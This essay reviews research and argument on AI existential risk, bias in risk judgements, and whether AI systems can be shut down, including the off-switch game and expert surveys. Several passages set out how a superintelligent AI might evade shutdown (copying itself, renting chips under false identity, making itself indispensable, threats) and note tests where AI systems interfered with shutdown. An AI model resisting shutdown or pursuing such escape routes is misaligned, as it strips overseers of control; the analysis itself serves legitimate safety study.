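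*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a larger test with news headlines. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments in 2024: 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about present harms such as biased decisions, some read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

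The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale in the third experiment could have been due to chance, after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. Availability predicts roughly this pattern, but readers who learn of a possible danger may also have good reason to raise their estimate, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations. People still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, so the headlines did not create a panic.

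Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether warnings about extinction distract people from those present harms. Cerf and Waytz, in *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, had called the warnings a "red herring". They cited research suggesting that people have a "finite pool of attention", so worrying about one threat leaves less attention for others. If so, the catastrophe headlines should have lowered concern about bias, misinformation and job losses.

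In most comparisons, headlines about AI catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms. People's ratings of how likely those harms were rose slightly in the second and third experiments, by amounts that chance could explain. The strongest sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. After correction, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 5.1% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. In the larger third experiment, the impact rating rose by 0.11 points, which chance could also explain.

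*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Reading five headlines once is also weak exposure compared with years of news coverage.

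The distraction argument is about more than public worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a version in which companies talk about extinction to look responsible while avoiding pressure over the harm they already cause, and politicians do so to draw attention away from their own failures. Both could happen without voters worrying any less about biased software. The experiments didn't measure how governments and foundations spend their money, or which laws get passed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues for dealing with more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. Someone could agree with that ranking without thinking that fear of AI is exaggerated.

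## The view that bias explains little of the disagreement

Pinker thinks people fear AI because they project human motives onto machines, and Critch thinks developers may trust their systems because they overrate their own control. Both could be right about the psychology without showing how dangerous AI is. On a third view, people disagree mainly about the evidence and how AI will develop, so pointing out biases seldom settles a dispute about AI risk.

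### A belief's cause and its truth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Suppose an anxious man says that his boiler is leaking carbon monoxide. His anxiety may explain why he thinks so, but it doesn't show that the boiler is safe. A detector would show whether there is a leak, however anxious he is.

The cause of a belief does matter when people have little other evidence. If the man has raised the same alarm every week for a year and nobody owns a detector, his neighbours can reasonably give his word little weight. They are still as uncertain as they were before he spoke, and have no reason to think the boiler is sound. Estimates of the chance of human extinction rest heavily on personal judgement, so the psychology of the people who make them is relevant, but discounting a high estimate doesn't show that the risk is low.

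Yudkowsky applies the point to a dispute about how fast an AI might improve. The writer Joel Garreau seemed to find a slow rise in a machine's abilities a more mature and sophisticated scenario than a sudden leap. Yudkowsky answered that this was a technical question, and that no one could use psychology to find "the exact slope of that curve". He thinks some accusations of bias are more useful than others. For example, a critic who says a forecast sounds likely only because it is detailed has to list the details, and everyone can then discuss how probable each one is.

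The number of named biases is another reason for caution. Davies and Roy-Stang put it at over 200, and complain that some are the same bias under different names and that there is no systematic way to group them. If each of 200 biases had a 5% chance of seeming to fit a given opinion, about ten would seem to fit. The same bias can also be used to explain opposite opinions. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that availability could make AI seem more dangerous after a frightening film, but safer when companies keep repeating that their products are safe. A bias explains a disagreement only if we can use it to predict who will err and in which direction.

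### Shortcuts that suit their surroundings

Some of the listed biases may not be errors. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) accuses researchers of seeing systematic errors where there are only random ones, or none. He calls an intuition "ecologically rational" if it works in the conditions where people use it, even if it seems to break a rule of statistics.

His main example is that most people think two heads followed by a tail (HHT) is a likelier string of coin flips than three heads (HHH). Psychologists called this a fallacy because each string has a 1 in 8 chance of coming up in any three particular flips. But if someone flips a coin four times, four of the 16 equally likely sequences contain HHT and only three contain HHH, because HHHH contains HHH twice. In 20 flips, the chance of seeing HHHT at least once is about 75%, compared with about 50% for HHHH. People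 usually watch more flips than the string contains, and in that situation their intuition is right. But Tversky and Kahneman's gambler is still wrong to expect tails after a run of heads.

The off-switch belief could be a shortcut of this kind. People learn from kettles, cars and office computers that switching a machine off stops it, and the rule is rarely wrong. Whether it holds for advanced AI depends on how closely such systems resemble those machines, so anyone who calls the belief a bias has already assumed that the resemblance is too weak. But Gigerenzer's argument doesn't show that the belief is right. People learn whether a shortcut is reliable by using it for a long time in one setting, and nobody has practice controlling machines more capable than people.

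Gigerenzer also reinterprets a study that Yudkowsky uses as evidence of availability bias. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 39 students how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. The students' guesses were too high for rare causes, such as botulism, and too low for common ones, such as heart disease. Gigerenzer attributes this to regression toward the mean: guesses that contain random error tend to be less extreme than the true numbers. If so, sorting the causes by people's guesses instead of by actual deaths should reverse the pattern. Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study in 2005 and found this reversal. When people guessed that causes killed 10 to 100 Americans a year, those causes actually killed about 50 to 500, so people seemed to underestimate the rare causes.

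Random error may not explain all of people's mistakes. Yudkowsky cites a follow-up by Combs and Slovic, who found that the mistakes correlated with selective reporting in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89.

The evidence on overconfidence has a similar weakness. In a typical study, people are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 100% sure. But if researchers start with the questions that people always answered correctly, average confidence is also only about 90%, which looks like underconfidence. Some studies used misleading questions, such as whether New York or Rome is further south. People sensibly choose Rome because it is warmer, but the answer is New York. A review of 130 studies found that average confidence exceeded accuracy when researchers had picked the questions, but hardly at all when the questions were representative. Yudkowsky relies more on the finding that people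 give ranges that are far too narrow, which Gigerenzer discusses only briefly.

Even the result about words with R as their third letter looks weaker. Tversky and Kahneman chose five consonants that, unusually, are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested all the consonants, people's judgements followed the true frequencies well, though the judgements were less extreme than the frequencies.

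### Bias as a weapon in argument

Lastly, Yudkowsky cautions that people can use knowledge of biases to dismiss any argument they dislike. He calls awareness of human fallibility "dangerous knowledge" for anyone who remembers only their opponents' fallibility. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people ask whether the evidence allows them to believe a welcome conclusion, but whether it compels them to believe an unwelcome one, a habit known as motivated scepticism. Yudkowsky fears that someone who can recognise many logical flaws, but looks for them only in unwelcome arguments, will change their mind more slowly than someone who can recognise few.

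He relies on two experiments that Taber and Lodge later published in full in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They asked 126 students in the first experiment and 136 in the second for their views on gun control and affirmative action. In one task, the students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing which organisation had supplied each. In another, they rated the strength of four arguments on each side. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed and warned them that they would have to explain the issue to other students.

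The students still tended to choose sources they agreed with and to rate their own side's arguments as stronger. The bias in the ratings was clearest among those who felt strongly about the issue and those who scored well on a 17-question test of political knowledge. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer examining arguments that contradict their beliefs. Some of this extra scrutiny is reasonable, because someone with good reasons for a belief also has reason to doubt an argument against it.

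Taber and Lodge also found that students' attitudes became more extreme after they read arguments from both sides. If this were generally true, more evidence could drive people further apart. Later experiments mostly failed to find this effect. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used a language model to write arguments about the issue that mattered most to each participant. In two experiments modelled on Taber and Lodge's, attitudes did not become more extreme, and in one of them people became less certain. Attitudes hardened only when the model attacked people's positions in vitriolic language.

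These experiments were about politics, so applying them to AI is an inference. They support Yudkowsky's worry that people will look for bias mainly in the other side, but they suggest that calm argument can still persuade people.

### Which premises people disagree about

If bias explains little, the disagreement should be traceable to particular claims. Truong, Puranam and Koçak tried to do this in *Why They Disagree* (2025), using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often last two or three hours. The September 2026 revision covers 491 of the first 493 episodes.

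Two language models separately summarised what each guest said about AI, then broke the summary down into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises that the argument needed. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This yielded 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. The models sorted the premises into five types: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, value judgements and definitions.

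The researchers then had the models pair optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic. If one person could not consistently hold both, the models searched for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a root of the disagreement if it did not depend on another clash. On existential risk, 40.1% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 25.7% forecasts, 19.0% facts and 11.1% values (what is good or bad).

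One pair consisted of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. LeCun compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of gradual improvement. Yampolskiy compared permanent control to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between them, with three roots:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up;
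- whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones;
- whether past success in countering new technologies is any guide when a single failure could be final.

Truong and colleagues describe the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to think engineers can build in the behaviour they want, while pessimists expect complex systems to develop properties their designers cannot anticipate.

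The method has weaknesses. The guests are prominent people, not a sample of experts or of the public. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but this check did not cover the later comparison of pairs. Members of the same team had earlier found that language models tend to attribute too many conflicts to beliefs about cause and effect, the largest category here.

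A more basic limit is that the study traces the disagreement to people's premises without explaining why they hold them, so bias could still have shaped those premises. LeCun may expect gradual progress because of his technical knowledge, because sudden change is hard to imagine, or both. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, which could reflect expertise, self-interest or the kind of person who joins an AI company.

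People may also disagree because they trust different kinds of evidence. In *More Is Different for AI* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt contrasts two approaches to AI safety. In the engineering approach, researchers start from present and past systems and look for problems that are already serious or likely to grow. In the philosophy approach, they consider the limit of very advanced systems and use thought experiments, such as Nick Bostrom's AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

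The two approaches can lead people to different conclusions about the same failure. When a self-driving car fails in unfamiliar conditions, an engineer may see an important safety problem. Someone who takes the philosophy approach may expect more training data to fix it, and worry instead about situations where humans couldn't supply the right data even in principle. In Steinhardt's experience, committed engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers tend to think most engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety. Severin Field's later survey of AI experts also found two clusters of belief.

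Engineers could accuse philosophers of being biased by vivid stories, and philosophers could accuse engineers of being unable to imagine anything unlike today's systems. Steinhardt began closer to the engineers but came to think that each side was missing something. He thought past experience was itself a reason to take thought experiments seriously, because machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained qualitatively new abilities as they grew. But he also thought philosophers underrated how much experiments on current systems could show about later ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against defining the field either by future catastrophes or as a branch of safety engineering, and for a broader concept that links this work to research on bias, misinformation and privacy.

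### When evidence of bias still matters

Evidence of bias is useful when it shows that an answer depends on the wording of the question. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended that year. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, so at least one group was wrong. The mention of an invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low.

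Gigerenzer would object that wording often carries information. A doctor who says "90% of patients are alive" five years after an operation is usually recommending it, while "10% are dead" sounds like a warning. In experiments, 80–94% of speakers chose the survival wording when fewer patients survived without the operation, so listeners are right to pay attention to the wording. Similarly, people who saw the chance of death by lightning before estimating the risk from AI may have taken it as a hint about the expected range. Their answers would then be more reasonable, but just as dependent on the wording.

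A record of errors in one direction, like that of the students who handed in their theses late, is stronger evidence of bias. Buehler and colleagues, who ran that study, also found that only 45% of students finished an academic project by the date they had been 99% sure they would meet. Forecasters can check predictions of AI progress against outcomes in the same way.

The three views make different predictions about six questions:

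| Question | If people are mostly complacent | If people are mostly alarmed | If bias explains little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people simply turn an AI system off? | Shutdown fails in ways they overlook | Ordinary safeguards work better than they fear | The answer varies with the system and its surroundings |
| Why do some people expect control to be easy? | They overrate their influence, even when shown obstacles | Those who expect it to be hard are imagining human motives | They make different technical assumptions |
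| How well do people judge fast growth? | AI progress outruns their forecasts | AI progress falls short of their forecasts | Errors go both ways |
| How well do people judge complex failures? | They underrate the chance that at least one safeguard fails | They overrate long, detailed disaster stories | People with the same assumptions give similar estimates |
| Do experts judge the risk better? | Technical knowledge makes people more worried | People with proven forecasting records are less worried | Experts stay divided, even after long discussion |
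| Can incidents, information or training correct the errors? | Estimates of the risk rise | Estimates of the risk fall | Estimates change only when people's view of the technology does |

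## Whether an AI system can simply be turned off

People can turn off nearly every machine they own, so the belief that AI can simply be turned off deserves a test before anyone calls it an illusion. The idea goes back at least to 1951, when the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested in a radio talk that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote the talk in *The Off-Switch Game* and ask how hard it would be to turn off a machine that had a reason to stay on.

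### The case for the off switch

At a conference in Stockholm in 2016, someone asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, about warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk that AI could be a grave danger. Schmidt replied that "the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers". According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he imagined people racing to switch off computers while the AI moved itself from one to another, until only one was left. "It's a movie," he said, and added that it was not possible in the current state of the world.

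Schmidt thought that people would notice the danger and act, and that an AI would have nowhere to go. The second claim was about the technology of 2016, and his view has since changed. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious users. In December 2024 he said that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it" (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*).

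The interviewer asked whether such a system could counter the attempt. Schmidt answered that "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism. Being ready is sensible, but his answer leaves open whether pulling the plug would work. In another talk, also covered by Futurism, he said that AI able to improve itself and make plans would no longer "have to listen to us".

Pinker's argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* depends less on people's alertness than on what a machine physically needs. Without human cooperation, he argues, even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". To improve itself, it would need faster processors, the infrastructure to supply them and robots to act in the world, and people would first have to give it control of much of the engineered world. His answer to the idea of a malevolent, tamperproof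 machine is "Don't build one." He also thinks that the laws and norms of open societies can adapt to keep technology serving human purposes, and that prophets of disaster underrate them.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, gives the most detailed version. It lists what an AI would have to run without people's help: mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centres, internet cables and all the supply chains between them. The researchers expected this to take a long time because robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and they thought each major step would give people a chance to reconsider. Until then, they argued, a superintelligent AI would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people, as people depend on the plants that produce their oxygen.

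The dependence is real, but it protects people less than the comparison suggests. People need plants but still decide which to grow and which to clear. An AI that needs electricity would have a reason to keep power stations staffed, but could have just as good a reason to keep the staff away from its off switch. The dependence would also take time to have an effect, because the chips already in data centres could run for years even if every chip factory closed tomorrow.

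An AI might also persuade people to build power plants or use weapons on its behalf. Richards and colleagues would deal with this as companies deal with phishing, by training people and developing software that detects manipulation. They think guessing at a superintelligence's tactics is intellectually interesting but gives regulators nothing concrete to do. Their remedy suits the scams people face now, but the two sides disagree, among other things, about whether it would work against a far more persuasive system.

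### The checkpoints argument

Torben Swoboda and six colleagues combined these remarks into one argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026. They call it the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and give it three premises.

1. Before a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, its development would have to pass several checkpoints.
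2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the last four checkpoints would work against a superintelligence, by which they mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and use unknown software flaws to break into military networks, so it would not need anyone to give it resources or weapons. It could prepare for a shutdown by storing copies of itself in many places, or by making itself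 so essential to power grids and banks that turning it off would cause chaos. It could also threaten to do damage if anyone tried to turn it off.

They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but misleading explanations. Competition gives companies a reason to play down a danger. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful AI, and no leading laboratory joined. (One of Swoboda's co-authors works for the institute.)

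A superintelligence that is defined as able to outplan and outwit everyone can escape a shutdown almost by definition. One reply from a defender of the argument is that weaker systems will probably come first, and people could learn from their clumsy attempts to escape. The Spectator similarly argues that a machine would only need to trick, bribe or frighten people if they could still turn it off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer that it might instead copy itself everywhere, or email a laboratory instructions and payment for a plague that only it could cure.

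The defender's reply is strong if people notice early attempts, because each one would warn them about the next, but it is much weaker if the first competent attempt is also the first to go unnoticed.

A second answer is that an AI's copy needs hardware to run on. A very large model can't run on an office laptop, and whoever owns enough specialised chips to run it may notice the electricity use or the missing capacity. But data centres rent out chips to strangers, so an AI with money and a false identity might be able to rent them instead of stealing them.

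The defender can also question what the failed pause shows, because laboratories that thought their next model was safe had little reason to stop building it and might behave differently if they saw clear evidence of danger. Swoboda and colleagues would reply that the economic benefits of generative AI were still limited in 2023, so stopping will be harder when there is more money to lose.

Even if all three premises are true, the checkpoints show only that people would have to fail several times before a catastrophe of this kind, not how likely they are to fail. Similarly, smokers have an opportunity to quit every morning, but we can infer little from that about how many will.

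### Six conditions for a successful shutdown

"Turn it off" sounds like a single act, but it works only if several things are true.

- Someone notices the problem in time.
- They judge correctly what has gone wrong and what to stop.
- They have the authority to stop it, or can quickly reach someone who does.
- They can reach every running copy.
- They and the people who rely on the system can bear to lose it.
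- The harm stops when the system does.

All six conditions have to hold for a shutdown to succeed, so its chance of success can't be higher than that of the least likely condition. None of the conditions involves resistance by the system, because a shutdown can fail without it. Three well-documented accidents show how.

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital began using new code in the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had forgotten to copy the code to one of eight servers, and a disused function on that server kept sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

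The program was ordinary software with no goals of its own, and the people who ran it wanted it to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained why they took so long in its October 2013 order against Knight. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated them as alerts. The firm had no procedure for this kind of emergency. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function there as well. Stopping the program didn't cancel its trades, and Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of stock it had never meant to buy.

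At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown made things worse. At 1:23:40 a.m. on 26 April 1986, during a test of the plant's electrical supply, operators pressed reactor 4's emergency button, which lowered control rods into the core. The rods were designed to slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, but below each rod hung a length of graphite, with water beneath it. As fully raised rods began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there sped up for the first few seconds.

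In ordinary operation this did little harm. That night, however, the reactor was running unstably at low power with nearly all its rods raised, and the power surged within seconds after operators pressed the button. In its 1992 report, INSAG-7, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, could not establish what had started the surge but concluded that the descending rods had probably contributed decisively. Soviet engineers had already observed the effect in 1983 at a similar reactor in Lithuania.

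At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, by contrast, the three running reactors shut down automatically, as planned, when an earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, because its radioactive material continues to decay. The heat is about 6 or 7% of full power at first and still around 1% after an hour or more, which is many megawatts in a large reactor, and pumps have to carry it away. A tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake and knocked out the power that cooling depended on, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2015 report. The fuel in all three reactors melted over the next few days.

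Unlike a reactor, a program leaves no hot fuel behind when it stops, but an AI system can start things that continue without it. It may have placed orders, sent instructions to people or released a computer virus. The plague in Yudkowsky and Soares's example would spread just as fast after someone unplugged the AI that ordered it. Chernobyl is a reason to test an off switch in the abnormal conditions where people will need it, as well as in normal operation. For example, cutting off an AI that manages a power grid could cause a blackout if it was halfway through a change.

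Whether people can turn off every copy of an AI model depends on who has the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off all its customers within minutes. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, cannot turn off copies that people have already downloaded.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes three layers at which people can intervene. Upstream, governments can control access to specialised chips, for example through licences. Midstream, a developer can withdraw access to a model or restrict what it can do. Downstream, the people who run a data centre can cut its power or network connection. Most people picture this last option when they talk about pulling the plug, but it works on one building at a time, so it is of little use against a model running in hundreds of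 places.

The fifth condition, that people can bear to lose the system, may fail even if the AI does not scheme. If a hospital replaces the staff who schedule its operations with an AI system, turning the system off also stops the operations. Anyone who suspects a fault then has to weigh the certain disruption of a shutdown against a possible later harm. The more useful the system is, the stronger the evidence people will want before they switch it off.

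### When a machine has a reason to stay on

In some controlled tests, AI systems have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Bengio's argument about unfinished goals suggests they may do this because a system can't finish its task once it is turned off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three other researchers developed the off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a robot would leave its off switch working.

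The game has two players, a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action would help or harm. It moves first and can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is

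0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it waits, and the human always knows which case is the true one, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The expected value is then

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting for the human's decision is worth twice as much as acting, so the robot has no reason to disable its switch. The decision gives the robot information, because the human would press the button only if the action were a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

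Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate of *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

This falls below 4 once *e* exceeds 1/3. A robot that expects the human to be wrong more than a third of the time would do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the human and act.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is worth less than acting when the human errs more than about 2% of the time. As the robot becomes more certain, it takes fewer human mistakes to make acting the better choice. If it is completely certain, any chance of human error gives it a reason to get around the switch.

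A robot can be right not to let a person turn it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear destination and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also deny competent adults an off switch.

For a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve, they derive a general rule, which in words is

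incentive to wait = (variance of the robot's estimate × how sharply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value) − (size of the robot's average estimate × chance that the human overrules it).

The first part is what the robot gains by waiting because the human's choices carry information. If they carried none, it would never gain. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if the human pressed the button at random.

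A designer could strengthen the incentive by making the robot less sure of what people want, but a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies makes worse choices. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The advice to designers is to make the robot's uncertainty well calibrated, so that it has as much doubt as the evidence justifies.

The model leaves out a good deal. The robot decides only once, and the human's button is its only way of learning what the human wants. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide for itself. The worked example also uses a simple error rate, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generally assume that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Their assumption gives the robot more reason to wait.

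Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers a robot that has information the human lacks. Even a perfectly rational human may switch the robot off for lack of that information, so a robot whose goal is to help will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown.

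The game's biggest assumption is that the robot wants what is best for the human. Companies train today's systems to complete tasks and to give answers that people or automatic tests rate highly, which may or may not produce that motive. The game therefore describes a system that would accept an off switch, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such a system. It does show that a robot would have a reason to resist being turned off, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself, if it were sure of its goal and doubted the person at the switch.

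### Requiring an off switch

Lawmakers and companies have begun to require that people be able to stop AI systems. These rules can lead to better off switches, but they are not evidence that the switches work, just as a fire code is not evidence that a particular building has a clear exit.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on how a system is used and includes software for screening job applicants and running critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to use a stop button or a similar procedure to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The requirement for a safe state matters because the Fukushima plant became unsafe even though its reactors had halted.

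Under the same article, overseers must be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles address the first three conditions for a shutdown fairly directly, but they contain less about copies outside the provider's reach or services that nobody can do without.

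Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its AI models that ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Under the code, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Finding out whether models behave as the code intends will require testing them after training.

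In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through online panels. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed. Support was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. It was lowest among voters aged 18 to 34, at 74%.

The figure probably overstates how firmly people hold this view. In most of the survey's policy questions, respondents chose between a proposal and the strongest objection to it. Here they only agreed or disagreed with a statement, a format that tends to draw agreement. The question also didn't mention what a guarantee might cost or how the switch would work. Elsewhere in the survey, support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was data centres without AI rules, but 38% when the alternative was data centres with them.

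The 86% also do not necessarily believe that AI can simply be turned off. A person may demand a guarantee because they think it would be easy to provide, or because they fear that nobody has one. The second reading has some support, since 84% of the same voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, and 82% said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

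Some people use "off switch" to mean a way to halt AI development as a whole, rather than a single system. A witness before Canada's Parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, described it as the technical, institutional and legal capability to restrict the most advanced AI if politicians decide to. The witness said the world did not yet have this capability and would need to build it. Pinker's "don't build one" depends on a similar capability, because one company's restraint achieves little if its rivals keep building.

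### Where the belief holds today

Many AI products can simply be turned off. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. The mistakes were easy to see, Google controlled the service, and customers could manage without it, so Google took the feature offline. Companies could do the same with most chatbots, translation tools and recommendation systems that they run on their own servers. People who expect these systems can be turned off have good evidence for it, so their expectation is not a bias.

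The belief becomes unreliable when one of the six conditions fails, which happens with existing technology. Software that trades shares or attacks computer networks can do its damage before anyone understands what is happening. No one can recall a model whose weights are public, though people can still shut down individual copies and block some misuse. If a hospital or bank relies on a system and has no substitute, its managers may be unwilling to turn it off even if they can. An AI agent that can send messages, spend money and use other companies' computers may have effects that continue after it is turned off.

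Organisations can prepare for failures like these. Knight Capital could have had alerts that people read, a person with clear authority to stop trading and a rehearsed procedure for doing so. None of these measures requires new science, and an organisation can check that each is in place before it starts using a system.

Nobody has experience of trying to stop an AI system far more capable than people. To be confident that people could turn one off, we would need evidence of how it behaves when someone tries. The claim that they couldn't rests for now on assumptions about what a superintelligence would be able to do. If that claim is right, the only dependable safeguard is not to build the system, and people would have to agree on that while still disagreeing about how dangerous it would be.

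## Who expects control to be easy, and why

Researchers have rarely asked people directly whether they think AI can simply be turned off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". About a third agreed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.)

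### What the experts answered

Severin Field ran the survey during a research fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% of them replied. Most had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn acquaintances, and safety researchers from his own fellowship. Those from the fellowship make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. All participants had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year.

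Field acknowledges that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply to his email. If those who didn't reply worry less about AI, the belief that AI can simply be turned off is probably more common among experts overall than among those who replied.

Field had a language model pick out the main objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, then rewrote the top nine as statements, including the one about the off switch. Participants rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the off-switch statement, 35% agreed and the average rating was 2.76, slightly toward disagreement. Ratings varied more for this statement than for any of the other eight. The table gives the average ratings for five of the statements, which are shortened.

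| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

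Some of these averages come from very few people. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. In that case, their ratings of the off-switch statement add up to nine, and since the lowest possible rating was 1, none of them can have agreed with it. By the same arithmetic, there were about 14 people from industry, too few for the small gap between them and the academics to mean much.

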